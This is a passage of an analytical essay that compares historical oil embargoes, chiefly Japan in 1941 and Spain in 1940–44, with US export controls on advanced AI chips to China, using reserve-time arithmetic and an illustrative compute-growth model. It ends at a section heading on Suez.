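# What the record of oil embargoes suggests about denying advanced compute to rivals

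## Oil embargoes and AI chip controls in outline

An oil embargo is a government's refusal, for political reasons, to trade oil with another country. Governments have proposed or imposed them since the 1930s, usually to stop a war, weaken an army or change another government's conduct. The United States has imposed more than any other country. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005) lists American oil embargoes against Japan before the Second World War, the Soviet Union in the 1960s and, from about 1985 to 2005, South Africa, Burma, Serbia, Haiti, Libya, Iraq, Iran and Sudan.

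Since October 2022 the United States has withheld from China the specialised chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, along with the machinery for making them. It does this through export controls, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Some people defend the policy as a way to slow dangerous AI development. Whether it can do so depends on what happens when one country cuts another off from something it badly needs, and the long record of oil embargoes offers evidence on that question.

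### Supply embargoes and purchase embargoes

In a supply embargo, the government that imposes it (the sender) refuses to sell a good to a country that needs it (the target). The United States did this to Japan in 1941, when it cut off oil. Japan produced very little oil and could not run its navy without imports. In a purchase embargo, the sender refuses to buy a good from a target that depends on selling it. Western governments have done this to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has enough oil for its own use, but the embargo threatens its income.

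Supply and purchase embargoes put the target in very different positions. A supply embargo forces it to draw down stocks, find another seller or learn to do without, while a purchase embargo forces it to find another buyer, probably at a discount. Chip controls are supply embargoes, so the Russian case, a purchase embargo, offers little evidence about how China might cope with a shortage of chips. It is more useful for understanding enforcement, because in both kinds of embargo the sender has to trace the banned good through shell companies, foreign ports and middlemen who are paid to hide it.

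A supply embargo can also be partial. Under conditional supply, the sender continues to sell a limited amount as long as the target keeps to agreed terms. Britain and the United States rationed oil to Spain this way for much of the Second World War, and American sales of one Nvidia chip to China in 2026 have worked similarly.

### Coercion, denial and delay

Whether an embargo worked depends on what the sender wanted. One possible aim is coercion, in which the sender resumes trade once the target changes a policy. In October 1973, for example, Arab oil ministers announced that production cuts would last until Israel had left the territories it occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians had regained their rights. Another aim is denial, in which the sender tries to make the target unable to do something, whatever its leaders decide. A third is delay, in which the sender accepts that the target will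 eventually gain the ability but tries to postpone it.

An embargo can fail by one of these standards and succeed by another. If a government rejects every demand, the embargo has failed to coerce it but may still leave its tanks short of fuel. Delay is the hardest to measure, because analysts must estimate when the target would have reached the same point with normal trade.

Governments that impose embargoes also have audiences at home. The Oil & Gas Journal history argues that the Arab governments knew the limits of the oil weapon in 1967 and 1973 and used it largely for its symbolic value. On this account, they wanted to absorb public anger, show solidarity and deprive extremists of an excuse to sabotage oil installations. Such an embargo can achieve what the governments imposing it want even if the target doesn't change its policy.

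American officials have mostly described the chip controls in terms of delay and denial. The Commerce Department tightened them in December 2024 to slow China's military modernisation and its use of technologies that enable human rights abuses, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). By the 1970s, the main goal of American export controls was already to keep rivals at least one generation behind in militarily significant technology, John Krige and Mario Daniels write in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. James Lewis's *H200*, an essay hostile to the chip controls, describes a decades-old hope of keeping China two generations behind.

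None of these purposes comes with a demand that Beijing could meet to have the controls lifted, so coercion is a poor description of the policy as a whole. The two governments did later bargain over particular chips, though.

### The oil cases

| Date | Sender | Target | Type | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–36 | League of Nations (debated, never adopted) | Italy | Supply | Coercion and denial: stop the invasion of Ethiopia |
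| 1940–44 | Britain and the United States | Spain | Supply, mostly conditional | Coercion: keep Spain out of the war, later end its tungsten sales to Germany |
| 1941 | United States, with Britain and the Netherlands | Japan | Supply | Coercion: halt Japanese expansion in China and Indochina |
| 1956 | Saudi Arabia; also the United States, by holding back emergency oil | Britain and France | Supply | Coercion: end the attack on Egypt |
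| 1967 | Several Arab states | United States, Britain, West Germany | Supply | Coercion: end support for Israel |
| 1973–74 | Several Arab states | United States, Netherlands | Supply, with production cuts | Coercion: secure Israel's withdrawal from occupied territory |
| 1965–79 | Britain, then the United Nations | Rhodesia | Supply | Coercion: end the white-minority government's declared independence |
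| 1973–93 | Arab producers, later Iran and others | South Africa | Supply | Coercion: end apartheid |
| Since 2022 | European Union, United States, Britain and allies | Russia | Purchase | Denial: cut the revenue that pays for the war in Ukraine |
| 2026 | United States | Cuba | Supply | Coercion: force political change |

In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France, and Washington separately held back the emergency supplies Britain was counting on. The Oil & Gas Journal article notes that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, did not impose the 1973 embargo, although many people think it did. The article adds that some Arab producers, including Iraq and Oman, stayed out.

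Most entries in the last column are coercion and none are delay, which is the main hope for chip controls. A count of how often oil embargoes "worked" would mostly measure how often governments gave in, which Washington has not really asked Beijing to do. The mechanics of the oil cases are a better guide: how long stocks lasted, who else was selling, what the target built or burned instead, and how it retaliated.

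### Why AI needs advanced chips, and how companies make them

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, meaning processing capacity. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations over large amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, can take thousands of chips working together in a data centre. These chips are usually descended from graphics processors, which suit the work because they do many simple calculations at once. Performance improves fairly predictably as developers add compute, so a developer short of chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for it. It can also serve fewer users, because running a finished model takes chips too. Some specialised systems need far less compute,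 as Sastry and colleagues point out about military uses in particular.

They also argue that compute is the easiest of the three inputs to govern. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and keep them from particular buyers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts an episode that illustrates the contrast. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

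Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and its rival AMD work out the layout of many billions of transistors, but neither owns a factory that could make the chips. Other companies manufacture them, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's H200. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch away material or deposit more of it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

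The other tools also come from a few firms. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names Tokyo Electron in Japan and, in the United States, Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA (which makes inspection equipment) and Cymer (which makes light sources).

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Without this memory, the processor spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have dominated production.

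Each of these stages is a possible chokepoint, meaning a stage controlled by so few firms or states that they can cut off supply. Oil production was never this concentrated, since dozens of countries pump oil. China still has computing power of its own, however. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

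### American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to tighten controls on advanced semiconductors from 2018. The turning point came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department branch that runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, as WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) describes. The rules also applied abroad, because under the Foreign Direct Product Rule the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. An American regulation can therefore bind a Taiwanese factory. BIS also restricted the work American citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories.

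BIS put these rules and the two that followed in 2023 into force before the usual public comment period had ended. One reason was to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling in the meantime, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Nvidia responded by modifying its chips for the Chinese market and selling them there as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains that BIS came to accept that the original limits had allowed chips that could train models almost as well as the best available. BIS lowered the limits on 17 October 2023. The new rules covered the A800 and H800, and BIS added 13 Chinese firms to its Entity List, the register of organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025). Nvidia then produced a weaker chip, the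 H20, to comply with the new limits.

Both rounds of controls left high-bandwidth memory largely unrestricted, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers were able to acquire it in massive volumes. BIS closed this gap on 2 December 2024. It also barred 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and listed 140 more Chinese companies.

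In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the "diffusion rule", which would have regulated AI chip exports worldwide. Close allies would have bought freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained shut out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

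In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies there from buying the chip, citing security worries.

### The H200 and the position in late 2026

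The H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20, though Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which it is not allowed to sell to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States took 25% of the proceeds. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and comparable chips.

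The government collects its 25% through an import duty, according to the interpretation in Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States before going on to China. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25% duty on importing such chips.

Companies applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although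 some of the approved buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. If the controls are meant to hold back China's military, approving sales to these companies seems inconsistent with that purpose.

Far fewer chips arrived than Washington had allowed. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August China was admitting some H200s under its own import licences, but most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

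On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, puts Nvidia's sales under the licences at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

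These figures are hard to reconcile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 apiece, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the Hong Kong stock was not in that quarter's sales or the count is too high. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so chips stored there legally have already passed American licensing and are waiting for Beijing's approval.

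In late 2026 the United States had licensed the H200 for China, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it and China was keeping most H200s out to reduce its dependence on American technology. None of the oil embargo targets in the table refused fuel it was short of. The United States was also tightening controls elsewhere, with a November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres.

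### Who compares chips with oil

People have made the comparison for quite different purposes. Pat Gelsinger used it as chief executive of Intel, when he was asking Western governments to subsidise new chip factories. He argued that oil reserves had shaped geopolitics for five decades, and that the location of chip factories would matter more in the decades to come.

In October 2023, the investor Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, warned an audience that "Chips is like oil back then," comparing the American chip controls to the measures against Japan before Pearl Harbor. Pringle (2023) reports the speech in the Fortune article *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*, but dates the freeze on Japanese assets to 1940, a year too early. Dalio worried that cutting off something vital, on top of the quarrel over Taiwan, could push the United States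 and China towards a war that he believed neither wanted. His reported remarks do not address whether the controls would slow Chinese AI.

Oil is one of several possible comparisons. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium, while Krige and Daniels look to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on technology exports to communist countries from 1949 until 1994. CoCom is closer to chip controls in subject because it also covered advanced technology. The oil cases add examples of targets that faced losing a basic input to their whole economy, sometimes within months, and had to decide how to respond.

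## How long a cut-off takes to hurt

A country that loses its oil imports can run for a while on the oil it has already stored. Its reserve time is the number of months until the tanks are empty:

reserve time = stocks ÷ (monthly use − home production − remaining imports)

The part in brackets is the monthly shortfall. Large stocks lengthen the reserve time, and so does anything that narrows the shortfall, such as rationing, new wells or a seller who ignores the embargo. Spain stored so little oil during the Second World War that a cut in deliveries could hurt it quickly. League of Nations experts tried to estimate how long Italy could hold out in 1936. Japan in 1941 is a good case for working through the arithmetic because its planners left detailed forecasts.

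### Japan's oil in 1941

The United States froze Japanese assets in late July 1941, and American officials then approved no licences for oil. *Oil & War* (Goralski and Freeburg, 1987) reports that by September Japan had about 50 million barrels in storage and had already cut its use to 75,000 barrels a day. The book's tables put Japan's own output in 1941 at about 5,300 barrels a day from wells and 5,200 from synthetic fuel and other substitutes. With no imports, the shortfall was about 65,000 barrels a day, and the stocks would have lasted about 25 months.

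Goralski and Freeburg write "less than two years", which is what you get without counting home production. Japan imported more than nine-tenths of its oil in 1940, so counting home production changes the estimate only a little, while the rate of use affects it far more.

| Rate of use | Barrels a day | Reserve time from September 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced use in 1941 | 75,000 | 25 months |
| Use in 1937 | 100,000 | 18 months |
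| Fast use, close to what a large war might need | 144,000 | 12 months |

The fastest rate is about 144,000 barrels a day. It follows from the low end of another estimate in *Oil & War*, that the 70 million barrels in storage at the start of 1941 were 16 to 24 months' supply.

Rationing produced part of the saving. In July 1941 the Japanese government banned sales of gasoline for cars and taxis, and people began driving vehicles that burned wood or charcoal. Cutting consumption from the 1937 rate to the reduced rate added about seven months of supply. Wolborsky (1994) points out in *Choke Hold* that Japanese civilians were not major oil consumers. Most of the remaining consumption was military, so further cuts would have been harder to find.

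The military's oil consumption is unclear. Admiral Osami Nagano repeatedly told his colleagues that the fleet alone burned 2,900 barrels an hour. That is almost 70,000 a day, which would leave only about 5,000 of the 75,000 for the army, the merchant fleet, industry and everyone else. Wolborsky puts the navy's use at about a million barrels a month, half of Nagano's rate. Nagano may have picked a period of heavy use, because the navy was pressing for war to start as early as possible and a high figure supported its case.

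Contemporary forecasts differed just as much. On 29 July 1941, days after the freeze, Japan's Cabinet Planning Board listed how long each product would last in military operations (*Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War*, 1941). It estimated that crude oil would last four to six months, ordinary gasoline two and a half months, heavy oil one and a half months and light oil about ten days. In early September the board's president, Suzuki, warned a conference held before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government limited civilian use (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). Wolborsky describes a milder warning at the same conference, that stocks would be severely reduced by mid-1942.

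Other estimates were longer. Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War* describes a late October conference at which the figure was about 18 months, unless Japan captured the oilfields to its south by March. Abroad, the Economist thought Japan's war supplies in general would last about a year under the embargo, or six months if it attacked southwards. *War Stocks in Japan*, a newspaper article from September 1941, reported that estimate. Time magazine estimated that Japan had enough oil for 15 months of all-out war. It put normal use at 28 million barrels a year, or 77,000 a day, close to what Goralski and Freeburg call reduced use.

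Part of the disagreement was about which barrels to count. The Planning Board left out supplies already issued to the armed forces, and the navy held 88% of Japan's refined fuel. Suzuki may have done the same, which would explain his early date. The larger totals look sound. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which drew on captured records and interviews with Japanese officials, puts stocks at 43 million barrels at the end of 1941. A fall from 50 million to 43 million in about four months fits a shortfall of roughly 2 million a month.

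The board was right to separate the products, though. Warships burn heavy oil and aircraft need high-grade gasoline, so a country may have to ground its planes while it still has plenty of oil in total. Refineries can turn crude into whichever product is short, but only as fast as their equipment allows.

Going to war would raise Japan's oil consumption but might also increase its supply. Suzuki expected that if Japan took the key points in the south within three or four months, some petroleum would arrive after about six months and Japan could make full use of the region after two years. In a study in early 1941, the War Ministry had compared going to war that spring with staying at peace under a complete trade cut-off. It predicted that war would lead to acute fuel shortages by the third year, but that the cut-off would deal a "fatal blow".

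Nobody found out which forecast was right, because Japan seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in early 1942 and began shipping oil home. Its real shortage came later, when American submarines and aircraft sank the tankers. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that oil imports from the south began to fall in August 1943 and had stopped by April 1945. Japan had to cut pilot training drastically, and even combat flights, while it still had over a million barrels of aviation gasoline.

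For Japanese leaders in 1941, exactly when their oil would run out mattered less than the fact that it would. Each month of negotiation used up fuel they would need if the talks failed.

### Why a chip shortage has no such date

Using oil destroys it, but an AI chip can go on calculating for years if it has electricity and its owner can keep the surrounding equipment in repair. If a sender stops all chip exports tonight, the target's data centres will still be running tomorrow. The cut-off stops, or at least slows, their growth. The equation therefore describes a stock that changes from year to year:

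next year's compute = this year's compute − retirements + home-made chips + smuggled chips + additional rented compute

If the sender allows some sales, as the United States has with the H200, those chips belong on the right-hand side too.

Rented compute is processing time that a company buys in someone else's data centre, often in another country. It lasts only as long as the rental, so the equation should include only the change from one year to the next. As with imported oil, a sender can cut off this compute almost at once if it can make the data centre's owner end the contract.

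Owners have some choice over when to retire their chips. Some chips break, but owners also replace working ones because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity and floor space. Sales shift quickly to newer chips. By January 2026, Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, while the new B300 brought in more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). These figures reflect when customers stopped buying the H100, which may be years before they switch it off.

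A chip becomes uneconomic when its owner could earn more by using its space and power for a newer one. A target that can't buy newer chips will probably keep its old ones longer. Its running costs rise compared with those of the country that cut it off, but its stock of chips shrinks more slowly.

### An illustrative example

These invented numbers show how the equation behaves. The sender and the target each start with 100 units of compute. The sender's total multiplies by 2.5 each year, so it has 250 units after one year and 625 after two. Each year the target retires 20% of its chips and adds 30 units of its own, so it has 110 units after one year (100 − 20 + 30) and 118 after two (110 − 22 + 30).

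The target ends up with 18% more compute than it had at the start, and less than a fifth as much as the sender. If nothing else changes, it cannot exceed 150 units, because at that point it retires 30 units a year, as many as it adds.

Leakage is the share of the denied chips that still reach the target. Suppose that under free trade the target would have bought as many foreign chips as the sender added to its own stock, 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second. With 10% leakage, the target gets 15 and then 37.5, on top of the 30 it makes each year. The table gives the sender's compute after two years as a multiple of the target's, with the target's delay in months in brackets. The delay is how long ago the sender had as much compute as the target has now.

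| Sender's yearly growth | No leakage | 10% leakage | 25% leakage | 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.9 (19) | 1.7 (16) | 1.5 (13) | 1.3 (7) |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 (22) | 3.7 (17) | 2.6 (12) | 1.7 (7) |
| 3.5 times | 10.4 (22) | 5.4 (16) | 3.2 (11) | 1.9 (6) |

If the sender wants many times more compute than its rival, its own growth rate matters most, as long as few chips leak. If it wants to delay its rival, as Washington mostly does with chips, leakage matters much more. The delay falls from about 20 months to about 7 as leakage rises from nothing to a half, but it hardly changes between the rows.

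This result depends on smuggling and other leaks growing along with the trade. If smugglers could move at most 15 units a year, the target would have 145 units after two years and be 19 months behind, compared with 17 months if leakage stayed at 10%.

Retirements have a smaller effect. If the target retired nothing, it would have 160 units, and the sender's lead would shrink from 5.3 times to 3.9. Assuming that the target's own chip output stays flat at 30 units a year favors the sender. If that output also grew 2.5-fold a year, from 30 to 75, the target would have 163 units and the lead would be 3.8 times.

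### How much compute the United States and China have

A growth rate of 2.5 is close to an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while buyers wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

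Epoch's figure covers new chips, but the example uses the total. When additions grow at a steady rate for several years, the total ends up growing at about the same rate, because by then most of the chips are recent. The figure also covers the whole world, so American compute may be growing faster or slower.

Epoch put the world total of advanced compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, The Decoder reports. This unit measures chips by the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their performance. The estimate includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch based it on company accounts and analysts' estimates because chipmakers don't generally publish exact sales. Sales figures are poor evidence of where chips are, especially smuggled ones, or of whether anyone has plugged them in.

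Dividing the total by country is harder. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be over 10 million H100 equivalents. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Combined, the two estimates would leave China with at most about 19%, or just under 3 million H100 equivalents.

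This is a rough ceiling. Counting the chips that other American companies own would lower it. But Epoch counted chips by owner, and Chinese firms may be renting some of the American companies' data centres abroad, which could raise it. If the ceiling is about right, the United States has at least three or four times as much compute as China.

The H200 licences were large relative to that total. Washington approved about 879,000 chips, some of them AMD's. Because the H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more memory, these chips come to roughly 6% of the world total and almost a third of the ceiling for China. Full delivery would have added substantially to China's compute in a single year, which makes Beijing's decision to keep most of the chips out more striking.

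### Buying ahead of the controls

A target that sees an embargo coming will try to stock up. In July 1940, a year before the freeze, President Roosevelt restricted exports of aviation gasoline. Japan responded by buying more American crude and refining it to aviation quality at home. After 26 July 1940 the US State Department licensed about 22 million barrels of crude for Japan, almost ten months' supply at the reduced rate of 1941. Much of it can't have arrived, since Japan imported only about 3 million barrels of crude in all of 1941. Japan's Cabinet Planning Board blamed shortages of gold, ships and storage for the shortfall in special imports of strategic materials. In early 1941 the United States also restricted sales of storage tanks and metal containers.

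Every 2 million barrels that Japan stored added about a month to its reserve time. Chips bought early instead add to the computing power a target starts with. Suppose the target in the example had rushed to buy before the controls and started with 150 units. It would still have 150 after two years, and the sender's lead would be 4.2 times instead of 5.3. That is a real gain, but the sender's growth would cancel the 50-unit head start in a little over five months. A buyer who expects controls does better to install chips straight away than to store them, because newer ones will soon outperform them. Washington rushed out its 2022 and 2023 rules partly to prevent such early buying.

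Some goods in the chip supply chain do get used up, as oil does. A factory that assembles AI processors uses high-bandwidth memory in every unit, so the formula for oil also gives the reserve time of a stock of imported memory. The same applies to chemicals and spare parts. When the memory that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls runs out, processor production will fall to the level that memory from Chinese makers and smugglers can support, although the processors already in data centres will keep working.

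### When a gap in compute becomes decisive

How much falling behind hurts a target depends on what it wants to do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A target whose stock of chips stopped growing could therefore offer today's AI services to many more people next year.

The compute used to train a frontier model, however, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. In the example, suppose a frontier training run takes 5 of the target's 100 units at the start. Two years later, a frontier run of the same length would need 125 units, and the target would have 118. At the low end of the range, it would need 80, about two-thirds of the target's total. The target could train for longer or find more efficient methods, but it would have few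 chips left for anything else.

Much therefore depends on when AI systems reach decisive capabilities, those that would give whoever had them first a lasting military or economic advantage. If that happens a few months after a cut-off, the target will have almost as many chips as it would have had anyway, and the embargo will have achieved little. If it takes two or three years, the gap could be wide enough to determine who reaches them first. Suppose decisive capabilities require 200 units. The sender passes that threshold after about nine months. The target never reaches it with no leakage and flat home production, but does so during the third year with 10% leakage. Over a decade, the target has time to build its own chip industry, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that home production stays fixed at 30 units a year.

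Analysts disagree about when decisive AI capabilities will arrive, and about whether any single threshold will matter so much. Japan's planners could measure their oil stocks and estimate when they would run out, even if they argued about which barrels to count. China's leaders have no comparable date, so they may feel less pressure to act before it is too late. That could change if they believed an American company was about to build something decisive.

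## When embargoed governments changed course

A government with little oil left may still refuse to give way. Spain is a good case for studying why some governments yield and others don't, because Britain and the United States controlled its oil supply for more than five years and changed the amount several times. Caruana and Rockoff (2006), in *An Elephant in the Garden*, used shipping records from the Spanish archives to work out how much oil arrived each month. With their figures, researchers can compare each cut with what General Franco's government did next.

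### Spain, 1940–44

Spain pumped no crude oil, and its attempt to make synthetic fuel had failed. Refining in the Canary Islands could meet only a fifth to a quarter of its needs, so it imported mostly finished fuel. It had about ten tankers able to cross the Atlantic.

Britain controlled shipments to Spain with a permit called a navicert. Shippers anywhere in the world had to get one from the local British consul before sending cargo, and the Royal Navy turned back ships without one. The United States at first protested that this violated the rights of neutral countries, but soon decided to cooperate.

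Franco won Spain's civil war in 1939 with German and Italian help. After France fell in June 1940, his government stopped calling itself neutral and offered to join the war on Germany's side. The British feared that Spain would help Germany capture Gibraltar or send Germany oil overland. On 27 July 1940, Britain and the United States cut off all oil to Spain.

The interior minister, Ramón Serrano Súñer, thought the stocks would last a month if Spain limited itself to essential uses. Caruana and Rockoff call this an exaggeration, but other ministers were worried too. On 3 August the foreign minister admitted that Spain had enough gasoline to fight for six weeks at most, according to a German memorandum in the State Department's *The Spanish Government and the Axis* (1946).

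Spain asked Germany for 400,000 tons of gasoline, about a year's supply, along with fuel oil, coal and wheat. Germany, which was already using far more gasoline than it produced, refused. American refineries could have made the same amount in less than two days. Romania had oil, but Spain didn't have enough foreign currency to buy it, and the tankers would have had to get past the Soviet and British fleets.

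On 7 September 1940, six weeks after the cut-off began, Spain signed an agreement to stay neutral and not re-export oil to Germany. In return, Britain and the United States would let it import about 80% of the oil it had used before the civil war.

| Period | Average imports, tons a month | Share of 1935 level | Spain's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | 0 | 0% | Agreed to neutrality and no re-exports |
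| September 1940 – July 1941 | 50,900 | 76% | Stayed out of the war while discussing entry with Germany |
| August 1941 – April 1942 | 30,400 | 45% | Accepted inspectors and a smaller ration |
| May 1942 – January 1944 | 44,300 | 66% | Withdrew most of its troops from the Russian front |
| February – April 1944 | 0 | 0% | Reduced tungsten sales to Germany without ending them |
| May 1944 – November 1945 | 42,800 | 64% | – |

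The ration also kept Spain's stocks low, so a new embargo would have hurt quickly. Stocks fell from between two and three months' consumption in October 1940 to about one month's a year later. Spain did have a large stock of aviation gasoline, part of it hidden, and Britain and the United States let it import no more for three years.

In July 1941, weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Franco announced that Spanish volunteers would fight on the eastern front. American officials began delaying tankers bound for Spain, holding one in a Texas port for several months. Oil imports fell from about 50,000 tons a month to about 30,000. The Americans wanted a full account of Spain's oil since the first embargo and their own inspectors in Spain to check it. They also planned to limit Spain to two-thirds of its 1935 consumption.

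Spanish farmers could not run their machinery, and the fishing fleet worked at a fraction of its capacity, but the government conceded nothing until December 1941, when it started sending the figures. By then the United States had entered the war and the German army was struggling in Russia, so Franco may have changed his mind for reasons other than the shortage. In April 1942 the American inspectors confirmed the Spanish figures, and deliveries rose. But Spain still had troops in Russia and a pro-German press, and was still selling raw materials to Germany.

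One of those materials was tungsten, a metal used in armour-piercing shells, which Germany could hardly get anywhere else. As the invasion of France approached, the Americans demanded that Spain stop selling it. No oil reached Spain in February, March or April 1944. Franco announced a temporary ban on tungsten exports, but German records show about 105 tons of ore arriving from Spain in February, none in March and 198 tons in April.

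Meanwhile Britain and the United States disagreed over the embargo. Britain got 42% of its iron ore from Spain, and British investors owned the great Rio Tinto mine there. On 25 April Churchill signaled that he was ready to make a separate agreement with Franco and have Britain supply the oil. Roosevelt had to go along. Under the settlement of 2 May, Spain could send Germany 20 tons of tungsten ore in May and June and 40 tons a month after that. Smugglers, with help from Spanish officials, moved as much as 512 tons more between April and early July. Spain had also promised to act against German spies, but two months after the settlement 201 of the 220 on a British list were still at large.

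Spain had not found another source of oil by 1944, and its stocks were close to the minimum. Caruana and Rockoff attribute much of the difference from 1940 to the quarrel between the countries imposing the embargo and to the demand itself. Staying neutral in 1940 suited Spain's long-run economic interests, but in 1944 the Americans asked it to give up a very profitable trade without compensation. Caruana and Rockoff add that Franco was by then more confident of surviving any anger over shortages.

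### Did the oil embargo keep Franco out of the war?

Caruana and Rockoff give the 1940 embargo much of the credit for Spain's neutrality. They argue that it showed Franco that nobody else could supply his oil and that his food imports could be embargoed next. They contrast this with Goda's explanation in *The Riddle of the Rock* (1993). As they summarize it, Franco wanted an empire in North Africa at France's expense and stayed out of the war because Hitler would give him only vague assurances.

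The captured German documents support both views. Spain's demands for entering the war included Gibraltar, French Morocco and part of Algeria, but also gasoline and grain. In September 1940 Hitler complained to the Italian foreign minister that Germany was supposed to provide all of this, and weapons too, in return for Spain's friendship. He also feared that the French might come to terms with Britain if they learned they were going to lose Morocco.

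Gordon (2000), in *El papel de España en la derrota de la Alemania nazi*, points out that Hitler had little to offer Franco when they met at Hendaye in October 1940, because he had already made an armistice with France. Gordon believes that Franco still promised at the meeting to enter the war, and that he tried to keep Spain out only after February 1941.

If Gordon is right, the agreement of September 1940 did not reconcile Franco to neutrality, and other evidence supports this view. Ten days after the signing, Serrano Súñer assured Hitler that Spain could enter the war once it had secured food and war material. In October he asked the Germans to keep the negotiations secret so that Spain would not lose shipments of Argentine and Canadian wheat. In December Spain agreed to let German tankers refuel German destroyers in secluded Spanish bays. This was hardly neutral conduct, even though the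 fuel was German and Spain had agreed not to re-export its own oil.

In December 1940 Franco rejected a German plan to march through Spain to Gibraltar the following month. He said that Spain was a million tons short of grain and had too few trains and trucks to distribute what it had. He also expected to lose some of the Canary Islands. Hitler replied that he had offered grain and that economic problems were not the real reason. Franco insisted that they were the only reason, but in the same letter complained that the promises about territory were extremely vague. Each man was trying to blame the other, so the letters don't establish why Franco refused.

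Both explanations could be right. Because Spain was short of oil and food, Germany would have had to supply it as well as satisfy its territorial claims. Caruana and Rockoff accept that Hitler might have brought Franco into the war with a firm offer of enough land. Britain and the United States benefited because Germany was also short of fuel. Otherwise, Germany might have offered Spain more than they did.

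### Britain at Suez, 1956

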